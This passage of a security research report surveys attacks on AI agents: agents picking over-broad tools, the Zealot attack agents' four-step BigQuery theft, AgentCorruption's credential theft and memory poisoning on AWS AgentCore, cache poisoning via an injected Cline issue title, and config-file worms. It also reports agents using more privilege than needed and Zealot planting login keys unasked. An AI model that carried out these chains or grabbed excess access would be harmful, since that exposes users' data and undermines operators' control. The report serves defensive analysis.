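| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.4% | 37.4% | 22.2% | 29.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 53.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.3% | 83.5% | 37.4% | 49.5% |

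The last column matters most for persistence. In about one in six scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.2 used a tool that granted access for longer than the task required. If agents do this in ordinary work, an attacker may find lasting access already in place, and a defender will have more trouble telling access the attacker added from access the agent added.

Temporary faults caused most of the premature use of broad tools in the better models. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool too early in 53 scenarios: immediately in 5, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Without the faults, its rate might have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%. The published rates were measured with failing tools, so an agent with reliable tools would probably do better. An outage could also lead an agent to use more privilege when nobody is attacking it.

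Some of these choices are defensible. An engineer who got connection errors from two tools might also switch to a third that seemed more reliable, without caring which had the narrowest permissions. But the engineer would normally know what the broader tool exposed. When an agent opens the whole workspace to answer a calendar question, it brings emails and files into its context, where an injected instruction can direct the agent to use them.

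The experiment shows a risk that the count of paths left out. Agents sometimes pick a broad tool over a narrow one, even when no task requires the broad tool. Removing the broad tool eliminates that risk, whereas telling the agent to prefer narrow tools gave only limited protection once faults occurred. Every scenario had exactly six tools, so the results do not show whether the problem grows as a company adds more.

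### From a web flaw to a copied dataset

Unit 42 tested how well AI agents could carry out the later hops, which take place in a cloud account. SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* reports that in April 2026 Unit 42's researchers described *Zealot*, a group of agents they built to attack an isolated Google Cloud environment where they had planted weaknesses. The researchers told the agents to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets, but gave no instructions for the individual steps.

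Zealot has a supervisor and three specialist agents, for networks, web applications and cloud services. The supervisor keeps the full record of what the group has found and chooses which specialist acts next. Each specialist receives only its next task. Starting from a machine inside the cloud environment, the agents proceeded as follows:

1. The network agent scanned its surroundings and found a connected network with a machine that ran a web application.
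2. The web agent found a flaw that let it make the application send requests on its behalf. Through it, the agent got an access token from the metadata service.
3. The cloud agent used the token to list the available datasets and picked one labelled "production", but the service refused access.
4. The cloud agent created a new storage folder and exported the data into it. It then gave itself permission to read the folder, and copied the data.

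According to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, the attack went from initial access to copied data in two to three minutes. Thompson also used the second step against Capital One. Google's protection against such forged requests, which the senators had contrasted with Amazon's, did not prevent the attack in this environment. Because the flaw was staged, the test does not show how often real applications on Google's cloud have a similar one.

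The fourth step is an example of an escalation path. The stolen identity could not read the dataset directly, but it could export the data and change who had access to the copy. A policy that denied either right would have blocked this route. The refusal in the third step was correct, but it only delayed the agents.

In another test, the first identity the agents stole had few permissions. The cloud agent noticed a link to a second network, and the supervisor sent the network agent back to scan it. The agents found another vulnerable application and a more powerful identity there. A script with a fixed order of steps would have missed this path. Zealot also took a step towards persistence without being asked. After breaking into one machine, it installed keys for remote login that would have let it return later.

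Unit 42's researchers wanted a fully autonomous attack but sometimes had to step in. The network agent, for example, would spend a long time examining an address that a person could immediately see was irrelevant. Two to three minutes is therefore best read as the time such an attack takes when it goes well. Most companies would still need much longer than that to notice a stolen token and revoke it.

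The agents in this experiment belonged to the attacker. They had tools for scanning networks and probing web applications, and they were told from the start to steal data. Zealot therefore measures what an attacker can do with a foothold and a token, but not prompt injection or what a company's own agent would do after reading a hostile web page.

### Whether the hops join up

Multiplying these results together, for example Opus 5's 0.2% by STAC's 35.5%, would reveal very little about the probability of the whole cascade. The two rates come from different models and different attackers, and the second assumes that the agent treats the instructions as coming from its user. Calculating the cascade's probability requires the chance that an agent which has just obeyed a planted instruction will obey the next one. That chance could be high if the model now treats the attacker's goal as its task,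 or low because creating a cloud administrator looks harmful in a way that reading a settings file may not.

None of these experiments measured that chance. The injection tests record whether an attack succeeds within a scenario, STAC starts from a fabricated history, and Zealot had no victim's agent to hijack. Persistence is the least tested part. Zealot's login keys were a by-product of an attack with another goal. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents chose longer-lasting access than they needed, but did not check whether an attacker could use that access afterwards.

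A direct test would need an agent like the release assistant, a web page containing injected instructions, decoy credentials that work on a test account, and a record of how far the attack got in each run. The researchers would then close the session, revoke the stolen key and check what access remained. Repeating the runs with one tool added or removed would also test the effect of adding tools, which the OpenClaw study did not do.

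## Demonstrations by security researchers on working products

Security researchers have taken attacks further than the controlled experiments did, on products that companies already use. One published attack, AgentCorruption, covers every step from a chat message to lasting access. Such a demonstration proves that an attack was possible on one product at one time. It is poor evidence of how often such attacks happen, because researchers choose the product, often build the agent themselves and rarely publish their failures.

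Much of this work concerns Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent-hosting platform. Researchers may simply have looked there first, so this focus doesn't show that other platforms are safer.

### AgentCorruption

Zenity Labs, a security research group, published AgentCorruption on October 8, 2026. The attack starts with an AgentCore agent that anyone can chat with, such as a customer-support bot. According to Cornelißen, the researchers built a simple agent and gave it a ready-made tool for sending web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch data from its metadata service and send the result to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack worked just as well with a shell tool instead.

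The data included temporary credentials for the agent's execution role. Eswar (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* that the researchers copied the credentials to their own machine, confirmed which identity they belonged to, and sent requests directly to AWS. They no longer needed the agent, so a monitor that watched only its conversations would have seen just one message from the attack.

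The role determined what the researchers could do next. They used the default role, which covered AgentCore resources across the whole region (one of the geographical areas AWS divides its services into) instead of those of a single agent.

| What the default role permitted | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| Listing the account's log groups | Found every agent in the region and the identifiers of their memory stores |
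| Reading every container image | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything else stored in the images |
| Calling any agent | Called internal agents that their owners never meant to be public |
| Listing users, sessions and events | Read private conversations between other agents and their users |
| Creating and deleting events | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Fetching stored secrets | Obtained keys for outside services connected to the agents |

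Most of these permissions would be reasonable if they applied only to the agent's own resources, since an agent has to load its image, record its conversations and fetch the keys for its tools. But the wildcard extended each permission to every other agent's resources. Parkinson and colleagues' measure counts pairs of an operation and a resource. In an account with 30 agents, six operations limited to one agent make 6 pairs, while the same six operations on every agent make 180. With the wildcard, the blast radius therefore grows each time the company deploys another agent, even if nobody changes the first one.

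The last row of the table also shows that a company could still have lost its keys after following security teams' common advice to move them out of files and into a managed store, such as AWS Secrets Manager. The role had permission to fetch the keys from the store.

### How altered memory kept the access alive

The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the researchers had already used them to write entries into other agents' long-term memory. The entries told each agent to fetch a web address before every answer and follow the instructions there. The attacker could change those instructions at any time without editing the memory again. This is the command-and-control stage in Brodt and colleagues' kill chain. Fadda (2026), writing on the Italian site Spcnet.it, adds that altered memory also made an agent forward later conversations to the attacker, even after the original access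 had ended.

People who used the altered agents would have had little reason to suspect anything, since they were still talking to their own company's assistant. They also had no connection with the public chatbot where the attack began as a direct prompt injection. The memory entries turned the attack into an indirect injection.

As with any altered memory, the attack works only if each agent follows the planted text again. Here the agent also needs a tool that can reach the attacker's address to fetch new instructions. An internal agent that could not send requests to the public internet could not have fetched them, though the memory entry might still have distorted its answers.

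The first hop is the part of the demonstration least certain to work at a real company, because the researchers wrote the agent, chose its tools and sent it a plain request. A support bot told to discuss only refunds, or a model with better training, might have refused. But an attacker targeting a public agent can keep rewording the request and start as many conversations as the owner allows. The later hops don't depend on whether the model would refuse, because they were ordinary cloud requests that the role permitted.

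### Agent God Mode

Unit 42 had already reported much the same problem to AWS on November 17, 2025. Its researchers examined the AgentCore starter toolkit, which creates an agent's runtime environment, memory store, container image repository and execution role. Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode" because the execution role used wildcards for memory, images, code interpreters and other agents.

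The attack starts from an agent that the attacker has already compromised. Its role can read or change any agent's memory, but the request must include the memory store's identifier, which contains a string that is hard to guess. The identifier worked as a kind of password, although nobody had protected it like one. The attack obtained it in three steps:

1. The compromised agent's role obtained a temporary token for the image registry.
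2. With that token, the researchers downloaded another agent's container image and opened its files.
3. A file of environment settings inside the image contained the identifier of that agent's memory store.

With the identifier, an attacker could read the other agent's conversation history or plant false entries in it. Unit 42 documented the download and the recovered identifier with working examples, but it only described altering the memory as something the permissions allowed. AgentCorruption provides better evidence for this last step because Zenity's researchers actually wrote to other agents' memory.

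The two attacks also obtained the identifiers in different ways. Unit 42 found one in an image, while Zenity's researchers read them from the names of log groups. Removing the identifiers from images would have blocked only the first method. Limiting the role to the agent's own memory would have made both methods useless, because an attacker who knew an identifier still could not have used it.

Unit 42 found another escalation path through AgentCore's *code interpreters*, which are sandboxes where agents run code they have written. Each interpreter has its own execution role, so code that an agent sends to it runs with the interpreter's permissions, not the agent's. Since the toolkit's role could call any interpreter in the account, an attacker could look for one with more powerful permissions and run code there. The interpreter would then be a confused deputy, using its permissions on behalf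 of an agent that should not have them.

Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes the same combination of permissions and notes that companies that overlooked AWS's warning could be running these roles in production. Unit 42, Zenity and Mitigant all describe roles of this kind, which leaves little doubt that the defaults were too broad. These demonstrations don't show how many customers kept those defaults.

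### AWS's fixes and its reply

The dates below combine Unit 42's timeline with the one that Cornelißen gives for Zenity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Unit 42 reports the starter toolkit's broad roles to AWS |
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can obtain credentials from the metadata service |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
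| January 28, 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| February 14, 2026 | AgentCore moves to the newer metadata service for all newly deployed agents |
| February 25, 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the default role stays the same |
| April 12, 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| June 22, 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
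| September 29, 2026 | Zenity finds that the role can no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or open Secrets Manager |
| October 8, 2026 | Zenity publishes |

AWS took 51 days to make the credentials harder to obtain, but far longer to limit what they could do. It narrowed the role between 161 and 260 days after Zenity's report about it, though Zenity doesn't know the exact date. If the two teams were examining the same default, as the overlapping permissions suggest, AWS had known about it for at least seven months by then.

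Because of this order, the more damaging half of the problem remained from February to at least late June. During that time, it was harder for an attacker to get credentials from a newly deployed agent, but anyone who got them could still reach every AgentCore agent in the region. A role created in a customer's account before AWS narrowed the default may well keep its old permissions until the customer edits it.

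AWS does not regard AgentCorruption as a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told journalists the findings were "expected and documented behavior". According to Eswar, AWS added that access from one account to another requires explicit authorization. AWS also pointed customers to its guidance on least privilege.

The reply is accurate about the metadata service. While the platform was still in preview, AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warned that "any code or actor running inside the VM [virtual machine]" could obtain the role's credentials. A customer who read that page knew that an agent with a shell could obtain the credentials too.

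AWS's reply is less convincing about the default role. AWS did not warn that these roles are only for development and testing until Unit 42 reported the problem. It also told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system", but many customers will reasonably assume that a vendor's default setup is safe enough to use. AWS's point about separate accounts is also correct, but AgentCorruption never left the account it started in.

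Mitigant notes that users are now advised to replace the starter toolkit with a newer command-line tool. But AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that the policies the newer tool creates, like the starter toolkit's, grant broad access and are unsuitable for production. A company that switched tools but kept the generated policies might still give each role more access than its agents need.

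Under the same guidance, AWS protects the virtual machines and the boundaries between them, while the customer is responsible for permissions, the commands that run inside the machine and "prompt injection prevention". A customer can realistically manage permissions by writing a narrow role. Preventing prompt injection is a lot to ask, since David C doubts anyone will ever fully do it.

AWS also recommends that an agent's role have no more privileges than the people who can call the agent. This is a good rule for an internal assistant, but anonymous visitors to a public chatbot have no permissions in the account. Applied literally, the rule would leave the chatbot's agent with an empty role, unable to read its own memory. The customer has to decide which exceptions to make, and the default role allowed far too many permissions.

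Software flaws normally receive a *CVE*, an entry in a public catalogue that scanners use to find outdated software. Fadda found no CVE for AgentCorruption, so companies that track security problems by CVE could easily have missed it. Checking for outdated software also doesn't reveal a role with too many permissions, because a role has no version number. Fadda reports no known use of the attack by criminals.

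### The AgentCore SDK flaws

Two other AgentCore problems did receive CVE numbers. Both were in its Python *SDK* (software development kit), a library of code for building agents on the platform. The library includes a function that installs software packages inside a code interpreter. The function inserts the package's name into a shell command, so a specially written name could add another command.

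AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a bulletin published on June 17, attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that the flaw affected versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 and that AWS replaced the list with a stricter check in version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust's researchers then bypassed the new check, so companies that had installed 1.6.1 were still exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records this second flaw on July 23 and gives version 1.18.1 as the fix.

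David C considers this sort of flaw preventable, because a programmer can separate the command from the data. The attacker doesn't have to make the model do anything strange, since the release assistant handles package names constantly. The model only has to request a package, and the name may come from a web page the agent has read or from the dependency file of an untrusted code repository.

INCIBE's entry describes the attacker as an authenticated user. This can be misleading when an agent is involved, because the agent may be the authenticated user while a stranger supplies the package name. A security team reading the entry could wrongly conclude that only its own staff can exploit the flaw.

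BeyondTrust used the first flaw to read temporary credentials from inside the sandbox. Mascellino lists three conditions for this:

- the attacker can influence the package name;
- the company runs a vulnerable version of the SDK;
- the company has created its own code interpreter and attached an execution role to it.

Without the third condition, the attacker could still run commands in the sandbox but would find no credentials to steal. When the condition was met, the harm depended on the role's permissions. The virtual machine's isolation held throughout, but it gave little protection because the stolen credentials worked outside it. BeyondTrust also warned that an attacker's actions could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs.

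Both flaws scored 7.3 out of 10 on the older version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on the newer one. These scores have to be the same for every customer, but the actual harm could range from almost nothing for an interpreter with no role to the loss of company data for one with broad storage permissions.

### Other ways to an AgentCore role's credentials

Researchers have found several ways to obtain an AgentCore role's credentials, including some that a well-trained model could not prevent. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that an attacker who already holds one particular cloud permission can read any AgentCore role's credentials without involving the agent or its model. AWS offers permissions for running commands directly inside an agent's machine, and it advises customers not to give them to everyone who may use the agent. Otherwise, an engineer with limited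 permissions could gain those of the most powerful agent in the account.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* examined a code interpreter in AgentCore's sandbox mode, which blocks most network access. The interpreter could still read from AWS storage, so it must have had credentials for its role. The sandbox kept it from contacting most other AWS services, but an attacker who copied the credentials elsewhere could use every permission in the role.

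The attacker would still have to get the credentials out. In earlier work, Unit 42 showed that a sandboxed interpreter could send data out through domain-name lookups, the requests that find the network address behind a name. Fadda reports that BeyondTrust separately found a similar bypass. A network sandbox can make theft harder, but it does not justify granting a role broad permissions.

A narrow role can also fail to contain an attack if agents share a machine. One AgentCore hosting option can run several agents on the same machine in the customer's account. AWS warns that any code on that machine can read the credentials of every agent there. An attacker who compromised the least powerful agent could then use the role of the most powerful one. AWS advises customers not to put agents that need different permissions in the same session.

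### A false alarm in a Kubernetes cluster

Straiker misled an operations agent without stealing any credentials. The agent monitored applications in Kubernetes, a system that runs and manages containers, and repaired faults. It detected faults using *telemetry*, the logs and measurements that applications produce about themselves.

The researchers inserted a false event into this stream to make it look as if a monitoring component had stopped receiving data. This fault does happen in practice, for example after a system update. In the event Straiker describes, the component had supposedly recorded 18,432 network events in 45 seconds but no complete requests, and its status was "detached". These details were consistent and pointed to a single diagnosis. The event also contained a plan for fixing the fault, and the agent followed it by deploying the attacker's container.

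This is a harder case for the model than a line on a web page that tells AI systems to run a program. The agent's owner wants it to read telemetry and act on it, and an incident record could plausibly include a repair plan. If the reported event had been real, deploying a new component might have been the right response. The model would have had to check the diagnosis against another source, such as the component itself, to discover that nothing was wrong.

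As in *LogJack*, the attacker only had to influence what an application records, and could plant the false event with a single web request.

The container lasted only 20 minutes, whereas a memory entry might last for weeks. An attacker could still do a good deal in 20 minutes, since Zealot's fastest theft of a dataset took a tenth of that time. The container's reach would depend on its Kubernetes permissions and on which other systems in the cluster it could contact.

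### Rogue Agent and the OpenClaw backdoor

Varonis, a data-security company, found a similar flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer chatbots, and named it Rogue Agent. An attacker with permission to edit one agent could reach the other agents in the same *project*, the unit Google Cloud customers use to group their resources.

Rogue Agent does not require prompt injection, so it is not evidence of whether models follow planted text. The attacker starts with permission to edit one agent, which might come from a stolen password or a careless contractor. The attack does show that the boundary between agents can fail at a second large provider, where a permission that appears to cover one agent also covers its neighbours. A company that lets an outside developer edit its least important chatbot may unintentionally extend that permission to more important ones.

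An attacker can also gain persistent access without a cloud account. OpenClaw, the personal agent system that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, keeps an identity file that describes how the agent should behave and becomes part of its context in later sessions. Researchers have shown that an attacker can turn OpenClaw into a backdoor by changing this file and adding a scheduled task, a command that the operating system runs at set times.

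The altered identity file affects the agent only when OpenClaw runs and the model follows the text. The scheduled task belongs to the operating system, so it runs whether or not anyone uses the agent, and without a model that could refuse it. An attacker could also use the task to rewrite the identity file at regular intervals. An owner who restored the file would then see the problem return unless they had deleted the task first.

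The task could remain even after the owner uninstalls OpenClaw. It also makes this a conventional infection, which antivirus software has a reasonable chance of finding. Such software has more difficulty detecting tampering in the identity file, because the file contains ordinary sentences and the owner is supposed to edit it.

On a personal machine, a hijacked agent can reach whatever the owner's account can open. For most people, this includes their documents and browser sessions logged in to email or a bank. There is no execution role whose permissions can be narrowed. The owner could run the agent under a separate account with access to a few folders, but would lose much of the convenience that made a personal agent attractive.

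### Whether tools or permissions set the blast radius

AgentCorruption needed only one tool. An attacker could get the same credentials through either the web-request tool or the shell. More tools might have given the attacker more ways to get those credentials, but would not have changed what the role could access.

In the AWS case, at least, the blast radius depended on the role and not on the number of tools. The evidence is close to a controlled comparison, because AWS changed the metadata service and the role at different times. The February change made the first secret harder to get but did not change what the default role could reach. The later change removed the role's ability to call other agents, read their conversations and fetch keys from Secrets Manager, though customers' agents could keep the same tools.

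An attacker who exploited one of the SDK flaws could likewise gain anything from no credentials to broad access, depending on the role. In the Kubernetes attack, the distinction between tool and permission hardly matters, because the agent's ability to deploy containers was both, and a defender could have removed either.

Tools matter more for whether an attack can begin, as the earlier count of chains suggested. A chatbot that couldn't send requests or run commands could not have fetched the credentials.

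An agent may also be able to do more than its number of tools suggests, because some tools are more powerful than their descriptions imply. The function that installed packages was in effect a shell. AWS warns that each AgentCore machine runs a local management server, and that access to it can provide a shell within the session. A tool that appears only to fetch web pages might reach that server unless the developer blocks local addresses. A reviewer should therefore check which addresses a tool can reach and which commands it can run, as well as its intended task.

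These cases are a biased sample, so they can't show what share of real agents have a role as broad as AgentCore's old default. Researchers look for broad permissions because a cascade that stops at one agent is less publishable, and several of the companies involved sell products that detect or limit such attacks. This bias has less effect on the comparison before and after AWS's change, which covers the same platform under two sets of permissions.

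The table compares the six cases. The last column gives the vendor's fix or, if there was none, the change that would have limited the damage.

| Case | Entry point | Secret | Reach | Persistence | Fix or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCorruption | A chat message to a public agent | Temporary credentials for the default role | All AgentCore agents in the same account and region, with their conversations and stored keys | Entries in other agents' long-term memory | Newer metadata service for new agents; narrower default role |
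| Agent God Mode | An agent already under the attacker's control | A registry token obtained with the agent's role | Other agents' images, memory and code interpreters | Altered memory, which the role permitted | A warning from AWS; a narrow role written by the customer |
| AgentCore SDK flaws | A specially written package name | Temporary credentials, if the interpreter has a role | Whatever that role permits | None demonstrated | SDK version 1.18.1 |
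| Rogue Agent | Permission to edit one agent | None needed beyond that permission | Other agents in the same project | Any edits the attacker makes, until someone reverses them | Strict control of who can edit any agent |
| Kubernetes operations agent | A false event in the telemetry | None | Whatever the new container can contact | A hostile container that survived recovery for 20 minutes | Approval for new containers |
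| OpenClaw backdoor | An instruction that the agent follows | None needed | Everything the owner's account can open | A changed identity file and a scheduled task | A separate account for the agent; deleting the task before restoring the file |

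## Incidents outside the laboratory

Coding agents have been involved in several attacks on real users since July 2025, and in at least one serious accident. Of the larger cases, only the compromise of the Cline package in February 2026 probably resulted from an injected instruction. In the others, the attacker used ordinary code or a stolen token, or there was no attacker.

### Amazon Q and the prompt that did not run

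Amazon Q is AWS's coding assistant. In July 2025, someone added a malicious prompt to its extension for the code editor VS Code, and Amazon released the altered version to the public. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and then their cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* lists the cloud targets as storage folders, servers and user accounts. To delete these, the agent would have needed AWS credentials already stored on the user's machine.

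Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces the events together from archived GitHub records. Dates are in UTC, except for AWS's bulletin.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13 | A GitHub user adds the prompt to the repository, then changes the packaging script to include it in production builds only, which keeps it out of tests |
| July 17 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the altered script |
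| July 18 | Developers remove the change |
| July 19 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| July 23 | 404 Media publishes its report, and AWS publishes a bulletin |

The clean version followed about 31 hours after the altered one, though Fortune (2025) puts the exposure at two days.

The attacker's code would have started Amazon Q with approvals switched off and given it the prompt, so this was not an indirect injection of the kind that threatens the release assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the intrusion to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had more access than it should have. The attacker used the token to commit code to the repository, so the attack exploited the excess permission before it would have involved the agent.

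AWS found that the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, and that no customer's systems changed. PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'* quotes the person who claimed responsibility as saying the code was "a wiper designed to be defective", meant as a warning. The public record doesn't show whether the error was deliberate, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an accidental one. Hiding the change from tests fits both accounts, since even a warning had to get into a public release to be noticed. The same person claimed to have received administrator credentials after proposing a code change in late June, but Zenity Labs searched the archive and found no trace of the proposal.

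If the code failed before it started the agent, the model never received the prompt. The incident therefore doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have obeyed it. PC Gamer's figure of 927,289 is the number of times the extension was installed, not the number of victims.

### The Nx packages

The attack on Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript software, did much more damage. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the developers' account. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. They had stolen the publishing token through a fault in an automated check on GitHub. The check inserted the title of each proposed code change into a shell command, so any commands in the title would run. This was the older, preventable kind of injection, and it involved no language model.

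Once installed, the malware itself collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, switched off approvals when starting any it found, and asked it to list files likely to be sensitive. The malware posted the collected data to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public and more than 2,000 distinct working secrets. The AI tools contributed little to these leaks. About half the victims had such a tool installed, and it often failed or refused. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because of default limits on which folders it could open. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder, which contained nothing sensitive. Overall, the AI step succeeded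 in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 files it helped to steal contained fewer than 100 working secrets.

The attackers rewrote the prompt at least twice during the attack. One version presented the search as an authorized security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

We can't learn much about indirect injection from these refusals, because the malware gave its instructions directly, as though it were the user. It already had the user's permissions, too, and could have searched the disk without an AI tool. Wiz suggests that using one made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also gave it more ways to fail.

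Attackers then used the stolen tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only when GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Owners had been slow to act, as they were when Demir and colleagues emailed them about exposed keys.

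### From an Nx token to a cloud administrator

One Nx victim suffered a full cascade. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes how a group that Google calls UNC6426 broke into the victim's AWS account. The report is dated March 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* (2026). Google's incident responders, Mandiant, investigated the breach and published only relative times to protect the client's identity.

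| Time after the first compromise | Step | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | An employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin, which ran the malware. It stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly, and an unidentified group began using it | Access to the company's GitHub environment |
| Two days | UNC6426 searched that environment with a tool that extracts secrets from build pipelines | Credentials for a GitHub service account |
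| Three days | UNC6426 used the service account to request AWS credentials | Temporary credentials for a deployment role in the production account |
| Under 72 hours in all | UNC6426 used the deployment role to create a new role | Full administrator rights |

With those rights, UNC6426 read files in cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruders.

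The attack did not require a stored AWS key, because the company's pipeline used OpenID Connect, a standard that lets AWS issue temporary credentials to a build job after GitHub confirms the job's identity. Temporary credentials are generally better than stored keys, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can request new ones at any time. The deployment role mattered more, because it could create other roles and give them administrator rights. Google Cloud thinks that removing this standing permission would have blocked the attack or greatly delayed it.

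This incident is the best real-world evidence that a secret on a developer's machine can lead to lasting access to a cloud account within days. It is not evidence about prompt injection, because the malware stole the GitHub token directly. The malware also tried to use an AI tool on the same machine to list files, but none of the later steps that Google Cloud describes depended on that list.

### The Cline package

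Cline, the coding agent mentioned earlier for its rules file, is also an open-source project on GitHub. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up an automated job in which Claude read each new issue and drafted a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job by opening an issue, and that the agent had access to a shell. The job inserted the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Nx's faulty check had also used a title written by a stranger, but passed it directly to a shell instead of to a model.

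The job's permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found a way around this limit and explained it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). GitHub's build service saves time by keeping a *cache* of files from earlier runs, and the issue job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who controlled the issue job could plant altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code, giving it access to Cline's publishing tokens, which could also be used to publish the main product.

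The cache linked a weak identity to a strong one, which an attack graph would represent as an edge. A reviewer reading the issue job's permissions would not have seen that link.

Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted title in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. In the Gray Swan test, Opus 4.5 had followed only 4.7% of single attempts. The setting probably explains the difference. The title sat inside the job's own prompt, next to the developers' instructions, and asked the agent to install a package before continuing, which build agents do all the time.

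Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times without getting it fixed. On February 9, Khan published it, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. While replacing its tokens, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that Cline used to check showed no active tokens. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected than the headline implies, because automated builds also download packages.

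Khan was not sure the attacker had come in through the issue job, and called it only the most obvious path. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found stronger evidence by recovering a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown user had opened the issue on January 28, with a title copied from Khan's test repository, which was public while Khan waited for an answer. Between January 31 and February 3, Khan had also seen failures in the nightly jobs that matched this kind of cache attack.

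The timing and method make it very likely that an injected instruction led to the theft of the token, but this evidence is circumstantial and doesn't include a log of the theft. Bargury dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared, but that is too early because the altered files had to wait for a nightly release.

Cline rates the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, the rest of the package was unchanged, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Bargury disagrees and calls the severity as high as it could be, judging by what the token allowed rather than the harm that occurred. The token allowed its holder to run any code on the machine of everyone who installed the update. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The same account had used ordinary command injection the day before to attack a test repository belonging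 to the software company New Relic.

### Attacks through agent configuration files

Since early 2026, several attackers have planted files where coding agents look for their settings. These files take two forms, which news reports often confuse. A *hook* is a command that the harness or editor runs automatically, for example when a session starts. An instruction file contains text for the model to read. Only the instruction file is prompt injection, because a hook runs regardless of how the model responds. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* points out that developers trust both as configuration.

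Most of the confirmed attacks used hooks. According to an analysis cited by Armor, a security company, Mini Shai-Hulud (May 2026) was the first widely tracked attack to persist through the configuration of coding agents. The attackers released its code on May 12, and a copycat compromised another npm package within a week. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes a related worm, Miasma, that attached one malicious program to seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Opening an infected project was enough to run the program. Antunovic (2026), in *Miasma Worm*, reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours of a malicious change to one of them on June 5. GitHub disabled some of these as a precaution, so they were not necessarily all infected.

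npm may have pushed attackers in this direction on July 8, when it stopped running packages' install scripts by default. Yassin and Rapoport (2026) found in *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier* that less than a month later the worm was using editor and agent configuration to run its code. On August 4, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of npm packages. The worm then added five files to every branch it could reach, according to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026). These hooks are a form of altered configuration, and every new copy of the project includes them until someone deletes them from all its branches.

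Attackers have also planted text meant for the model, with less clear results. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, analyses malicious npm packages from February 2026 whose names resembled those of popular ones. Another write-up, also titled *SANDWORM_MODE*, reports at least 19 packages and says that the malware installed an MCP server carrying a prompt injection for coding assistants. This shows what the attackers intended, but not whether any assistant obeyed. One development team, codingeagles (2026), says that injected instructions led the coding agent on its own machine to spread malware. The team links this to a campaign that infected over 1,900 GitHub repositories. Its account is uncorroborated, and the number of infected repositories is not a count of successful injections.

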